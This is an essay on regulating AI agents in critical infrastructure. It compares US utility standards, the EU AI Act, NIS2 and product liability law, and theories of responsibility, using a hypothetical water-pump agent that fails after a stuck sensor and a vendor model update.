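US electric utilities already work under binding security rules, and there is a strong reason to extend those rules to the behaviour of AI models. When one utility makes a bad switching decision, its neighbours may lose power too, but the utility that saved money on testing does not bear their losses. Voluntary guidance does not change this incentive to test too little. A common rule would also give vendors a reason to offer fixed versions to every customer, including those too small to demand them.

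In *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, Justice describes a similar argument about the AI industry. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in a report that the protection of AI systems should not depend on voluntary corporate measures alone. The report is about attacks on AI infrastructure, and its reasoning applies only partly to a utility's choice of tool because utilities already have a regulator.

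The main argument against new rules is that they arrive slowly. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), the final draft of the revised change-control standard, dates the first formal request for the project to March 2016. Compliance becomes mandatory in July 2028, more than 12 years later. At that pace, a rule on model updates begun today would take effect in 2039, and its definitions might no longer fit the technology. NERC can issue guidance much faster. Its *Standards, Compliance, and Enforcement Bulletin* (2025) invited comments on a draft guideline about responding to incidents that vendors identify. That guideline could be a model for one on AI updates.

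Binding rules also cost money, and small utilities have fewer staff to share the work. A separate order from FERC (2026) strengthened the security rules for low-impact systems. FERC estimated the changes would affect 1,673 organisations and cost each of the 406 small ones about $34,000, including three years of paperwork. It did not consider this a significant economic burden. Requiring 3,000 tests for every update could cost more than that in engineers' time alone, and some utilities would respond by giving up useful tools.

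The US government is paying attention to the grid, mostly because of attackers. Regan (2026), in *Powering the Future*, reports that President Trump declared the security of the bulk power system a national emergency in August. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group for OT security, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, drawn from four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Its aims include stronger basic cybersecurity and wider use of AI for defence. More proposals are due on 9 December, when the Institute for Security and Technology will present the results of a project on AI-related cyber disruption at its *100 Days Later* (2026) event. A utility could follow all the advice on attackers and still miss an update from a vendor it trusts.

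The arguments about speed and cost are stronger against detailed rules than against a short one. A short rule could require a utility to know which model version its control room uses for advice, test a new version before staff rely on it, and be able to restore the previous version. NERC could leave the number of test cases and the length of trials to guidance, which it can revise as models change. Until such a rule exists, a guideline with sample contract terms would help most, because contracts that utilities sign this winter may still be in force when the next standard takes effect.

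Even a short rule needs exceptions, and Order No. 919 offers a precedent for handling them. NERC had proposed letting a utility skip certain requirements that its system could not meet, as with a "black box" device that allows little configuration, and choose its own substitute protection. FERC objected that nobody could oversee exceptions that utilities granted themselves. It approved the wording but told NERC to develop clear criteria, mandatory reporting by utilities and an annual summary for the commission. The same arrangement could cover a utility whose vendor cannot or will not identify its model version. The utility would report this and describe what it does instead, and the regulator could see how many others are in the same position.

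## European law: who must keep logs, oversee the system and answer for harm

The European Union has a law written for AI, the AI Act, while North American reliability standards do not mention AI. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts the Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most regulators elsewhere have issued. The Act divides duties among the companies that build, sell and use an AI system. Two EU directives add rules on cybersecurity and on compensation for defective products.

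Suppose a city water operator in the EU buys an agent that adjusts pumps and valves every few minutes to reduce leakage and electricity use. The vendor built it around a general-purpose AI model from another company. The vendor starts selling the agent in January 2028, and the operator puts it into service that month. In March the vendor replaces the model. Three weeks later, at two in the morning, a pressure sensor sticks at a high reading, so the agent slows the pumps, and pressure collapses across one district.

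The water supply fails for nine hours. Pressure normally keeps groundwater out of leaky pipes, so without it dirty water seeps in and 40 people fall ill. When the pumps restart, a surge bursts a main and floods several homes. A café loses a day's takings. One employee is on shift in the control room.

### When the agent is a safety component

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists several kinds, including those intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure.

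In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience qualify only if their failure would endanger health and safety.

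Under the wording of the Omnibus, the agent is probably a safety component, even though the vendor sells it to save water and electricity. Because of that purpose, it does not meet the purpose test, but it does meet the failure test because it controls the pumps directly and low pressure can make people ill.

The European Commission's draft guidelines are less clear. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), they count a system as a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, and they exclude tools that only optimise performance or cost. The draft dates from May, two months before the final text of the Omnibus, and the Commission took comments on it until 23 July. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

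The Commission's examples, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists, help to place different versions of the water system.

| Version of the system | High-risk? | Closest example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in the drinking-water network | Yes | The Commission's own example |
| Agent that controls pumps, with nothing else to keep pressure up | Probably | Its failure endangers health |
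| The same agent, with a separate controller that enforces a minimum pressure | Arguable | A gas-pipeline maintenance tool is exempt because independent safety systems keep working |
| Demand forecast that staff use to plan pumping | Probably not | Electricity demand forecasting is exempt |
| Software that only looks for cyberattacks | No | Cybersecurity tools are exempt |

The third row gives operators a reason to install independent protection, which a cautious engineer would want anyway. But if an operator relies on this argument, the Act's logging and oversight duties no longer apply. The operator will need those logs and that oversight if the separate controller and the agent fail at the same time.

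Some of the Commission's electricity examples are hard to reconcile with the Omnibus. The Service Desk lists a tool that forecasts grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals as not high-risk because it sees no direct link to harm. Yet it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply. A court that applied the failure test literally might classify the tool as high-risk.

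The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification on a system's intended purpose, so the agent would remain high-risk even if a person had to approve each pump change. The vendor also could not avoid the rules by splitting the agent into one module that reads sensors and another that moves valves, because the Commission would assess linked agents as a whole.

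McCann FitzGerald reports that the draft also makes the system high-risk only if the member state has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on resilience. Two towns could therefore buy the same agent and only one would come under the high-risk rules, even though contaminated water is equally harmful in both. The rest of this example assumes that the state has designated the operator.

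### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, including water supply (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

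Older systems used by private operators have no such deadline. The rules apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the start date. According to the preamble of the Omnibus, once the vendor has lawfully sold one unit, the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If the vendor had sold its first agent in November 2027, it could have supplied an identical one to a private water company in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

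This exemption gives vendors a reason to keep an old design even when a safer one exists. The March model update matters legally because a significant change would end the exemption. The Act's original preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which partly means a change the vendor did not plan for in its first conformity assessment. That test is awkward to apply to a system that was never assessed.

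The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A vendor that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

### Duties of the vendor, operator and model developer

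Under the Act, the provider is the company that sells a system under its own name, here the vendor, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, here the water operator.

| Duty | Vendor | Water operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, test the result and repeat this throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions, monitor the agent and suspend it if it presents a risk |
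| Logs | Build in automatic recording of events and keep any logs it controls for at least six months | Keep any logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the agent so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
| Accuracy and robustness | Achieve and declare a suitable level of accuracy, and make the agent resilient to faults | Ensure that input data under its control are relevant and representative |
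| Serious incidents | Investigate and report to the national authority | Inform the vendor immediately, then the authority |

The vendor and the operator may both have breached their duties over the stuck sensor. A sensor fault is a foreseeable risk, so the vendor should have tested for it. The operator owned the sensor and was responsible for the quality of the data sent to the agent.

The logging rule requires less than the audit record described earlier for a purchasing agent. The log must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act specifies its contents only for remote biometric identification. A vendor could log every pump command and still leave out the model version, which matters in a dispute about an update.

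The Act's oversight rules require the vendor to provide a stop button and to enable staff to stay aware of automation bias. The experiments with air traffic controllers give reason to doubt that good design alone can keep staff aware of it, so the operator's duty to provide competent people with real authority may matter more.

Since August 2025, the model developer has had separate duties to document its general-purpose model and give information to companies that build on it. It must also agree in writing with the vendor on the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs to comply. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty. Releasing a component under a free and open-source licence exempts its developer from the duty, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

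An operator can become a provider without intending to. If it buys a general office agent and gives that agent control of the pumps, it changes the agent's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the duties listed in the vendor's column of the table. The original vendor normally has to help by supplying documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing. The vendor does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one, so the operator needs to read the terms of use before connecting the agent to the pumps.

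The Act gives the employee on shift no duties. Fines for breaching the duties in the table can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower figure, and the Omnibus extended this to "small mid-caps", the next size up. If the vendor has 400 staff and a turnover of €80 million, this change cuts its maximum fine from €15 million to €2.4 million.

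### Exceptions for critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure is exempt from several rules that apply to other high-risk systems. The water operator does not have to assess the agent's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The vendor registers the agent with national authorities rather than in the EU database. Residents have no right under the Act to an explanation of the agent's role in a decision that affects them, although a person refused a loan by a high-risk system has that right.

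Some of these exceptions are easy to defend. A public list of the agents that control water networks would help attackers, and a pressure setting is not a decision about a particular person. But the exceptions also give the public fewer ways to discover a badly run agent before it fails.

Vendors of most high-risk systems in Annex III, including those for critical infrastructure, check their own compliance without an outside assessor. National authorities supervise them afterwards. The EU's AI Office has exclusive authority over many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, but the Omnibus excludes critical infrastructure from that authority.

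An operator that builds its own agent may also have less to report. The AI Act requires providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU law to report only incidents that breach fundamental-rights obligations. Lawyers could dispute whether the cybersecurity rules below impose equivalent duties.

### NIS2 and the reporting deadlines

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers drinking-water suppliers. It takes effect through national laws, which were due by October 2024. Critical entities automatically count as "essential" entities, the directive's stricter class.

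NIS2 requires an operator's management body to approve its cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training, and its members can be held liable for breaches of these rules. The measures must cover incident handling, business continuity and suppliers. They should clearly cover an agent that controls pumps and connects to an outside vendor, although the management body does not have to approve each piece of software.

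The directive's definition of an incident covers events that compromise data, or services that depend on network and information systems, even when there is no attacker. The stuck sensor corrupted the data that the agent used, so the failure may count as an incident even if, as a lawyer might argue, tap water is not such a service. A cautious operator would report it, since an unnecessary warning does little harm. If staff learn of the failure at 02:30 on a Tuesday, the deadlines are as follows.

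| Who reports | Deadline | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, under NIS2 | Early warning by 02:30 on Wednesday | Significant incident |
| Operator, under NIS2 | Fuller notification by 02:30 on Friday | The same incident |
| Operator, under NIS2 | Final report within a month of that notification | The same incident |
| Vendor, under the AI Act | Two days after learning of it | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
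| Vendor, under the AI Act | Ten days | A death |
| Vendor, under the AI Act | 15 days | Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health |

The vendor has to report before the deadline if it establishes a likely link between the agent and the harm. A nine-hour outage is serious but perhaps not irreversible, so the vendor would probably have 15 days, the limit for the illnesses. Under the AI Act, the vendor must also tell the authorities before it changes the agent in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. If the vendor rushes out a corrected model on Tuesday morning, it could destroy the best evidence of why the old one failed.

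For essential entities, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As a last resort, authorities can have a chief executive temporarily barred from managing the company. Member states may limit or exclude fines for public administration, so the fines an operator faces can depend on its legal form.

### Compensation for residents

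Fines go to the state, so the people who fell ill need a different law to claim compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly covers software. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers only products that companies first sell or start using after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

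Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for certain losses. It covers the 40 people who fell ill and the residents whose homes flooded. It does not cover the café's lost takings, the operator's repair bill or the inconvenience of nine hours without water. The café and the operator have to rely on contracts and national law to recover their losses.

| Party | Likely claim against it | Main defences |
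|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Maker of a defective component | The model was sound, or the fault lay in the vendor's design or instructions |
| Vendor | Maker of a defective product | The agent was not defective, or nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge then available |
| Water operator | Negligence or breach of its supply duties, under national law | It followed the instructions, trained its staff and had a working fallback |
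| Employee | Usually discipline at work, since the employer normally pays for staff negligence | She lacked the time, information, training or authority to prevent the failure |

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The vendor cannot use that defence if the March update caused the defect, because it controlled the update. An unannounced model change, which North American utilities may never record, therefore counts against the vendor in a European court. The vendor would also struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, because engineers have known about stuck sensors for decades. Some member states do not allow that defence.

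If a defect and a mistake by the employee or the operator together cause the harm, the vendor still owes the residents the full amount. Suppose the residents' losses come to €2 million and a court later finds the operator 40 percent responsible. The vendor pays the residents €2 million and may then be able to recover €800,000 from the operator under national law.

Claims against the operator vary by country. The Commission proposed a directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

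### How a missing log changes the case

A resident who wants compensation has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Few residents could do this for a pump-control agent, so the directive lets courts help them. If a resident presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also presume a defect, which the vendor then has to disprove.

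| What happened to the log | Effect on a resident's claim against the vendor |
|---|---|
| The vendor never built in logging that the law requires | The court presumes a defect |
| The vendor holds the log but does not disclose it | The court presumes a defect |
| The vendor deleted it lawfully after six months | No presumption on this ground, so the resident needs another |
| The operator deleted its own copy | No presumption against the vendor on this ground, but the vendor may lose evidence that it needs |

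The first row applies only if a law requires the logging. The AI Act requires it only for high-risk agents, so the dispute over safety components also affects what residents have to prove. Even without a logging requirement, a court presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A pump agent that cuts off a district's water would probably meet that test. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the resident shows that the defect or link is likely.

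Six months is a short time to keep a log, because residents generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A vendor that deletes its logs on the first permitted day would have nothing to show that the agent worked correctly or that the operator had ignored a warning. After an incident, both companies should keep every relevant record until the last claim is settled.

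The operator has similar reasons to keep its copy of the log. Without it, the operator may be unable to show that the agent received a correct minimum-pressure setting, and could lose both its defence against the café and its contract claim against the vendor. The log may matter most to the employee, because it could be the only proof that her screen showed normal pressure until five minutes before the supply failed.

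### Matthias's responsibility gap

Victims can receive compensation without anyone being to blame, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone is to blame when a learning machine causes harm. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that such machines can leave nobody responsible. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to influence it. A machine that learns its own rules may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user can predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

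The engineers in the water case knew that pressure could fall too low, and they could have installed a separate controller to enforce a minimum. Being able to limit the possible outcomes in this way is enough to make someone responsible for not doing so, even if nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of pump commands.

Matthias's argument is stronger for a hazard that nobody had listed. Suppose the agent had kept every pressure within limits but repeatedly reversed the flow in an old pipe, which loosened rust and made the water unsafe. If no engineer could reasonably have foreseen this, it is hard to blame anyone. Even then, according to the preamble of the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. But part of Matthias's gap may remain in law where states allow the defence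 that nobody could have discovered the defect.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, is concerned that the person closest to an automated system will be blamed for failures over which they had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because taking the blame protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a misleading indicator light contributed to the staff's mistakes.

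The employee on the night shift is in this position, and an inquiry could easily conclude that she failed to press the stop button. Simple arithmetic can test that finding. Suppose pressure fell by 0.2 bar a minute, a second sensor raised an alarm at 2.5 bar, and groundwater could enter below 1.5 bar. She had

(2.5 − 1.5) / 0.2 = 5 minutes

If she needed four minutes to find the cause and the pumps took three to restore pressure, she could not have prevented the contamination. An alarm set at 3 bar would have given her 7.5 minutes, which was just enough, so whoever chose the alarm level had more control over the outcome than she did.

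Elish's argument does not clear the employee of all blame if the log shows that she had switched off the alarm to sleep. The AI Act could reduce the problem Elish describes, because it requires operators to give overseers authority and support. It could also make the problem worse, because it ensures that a named person is on duty when the agent fails, and careless investigators might blame that person without looking for other causes.

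### Responsibility for choosing to deploy

One reply to both arguments is that an organisation chose to use the machine. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to allocate responsibility as they develop and adopt the technology. The water operator decided to let the agent control pumps at night, with one person on duty and no separate minimum-pressure control. Because it knew those facts and could have changed them, its decision meets Matthias's conditions of knowledge and control, even if the agent's commands do not.

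The reply is less convincing when the operator had little choice. A small town may have only two vendors to choose from and no way to inspect either one's model. The town can still decide how much the agent may control, but the vendor decided to sell an agent that could not handle a stuck sensor, and knew far more about that agent than the town did. Responsibility for deployment therefore has to include the vendor's decision to sell.

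John Danaher described a different problem in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). After serious harm, people often want a guilty individual to be punished, and a company paying damages does not satisfy them. If a resident had died, the family might feel that nobody had answered for it. An inquiry that gives in to this demand is likely to blame the employee on shift, as Elish fears.

Johnson's approach is the most useful for infrastructure because it does not depend on finding a guilty mind. It requires someone to explain the outcome and bear the consequences, and the vendor and operator can do both. European law largely follows this approach by placing duties on the companies that sell and use the agent. It is weaker on explanation, since the AI Act gives the residents most affected no right to an explanation, and they may have to sue to see the evidence.

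### Montana's shorter rule

Montana enacted a much shorter rule in 2025 as part of its Right to Compute Act, Senate Bill 212. Most of the act limits the government's power to restrict lawful private computing. Any restriction must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. When an AI system wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure, the act requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk-management policy that considers NIST's framework, an international AI standard or another recognised framework.

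If the water failure happened in Montana, this section would require the utility to have a policy, but the utility could write it after putting the agent into service. The section would not set a retention period for logs or a deadline for reporting the failure, and it would place no duty on the vendor or the model developer. Residents would have to rely mainly on ordinary state liability law, and US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

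A small utility can comply with the Montana rule without a lawyer, and the rule applies whether or not the agent is a safety component, because it depends on what the AI controls. But a plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance, and US law already requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to have emergency response plans. If a court accepted one of those plans, a utility might comply with a document that barely mentions AI.
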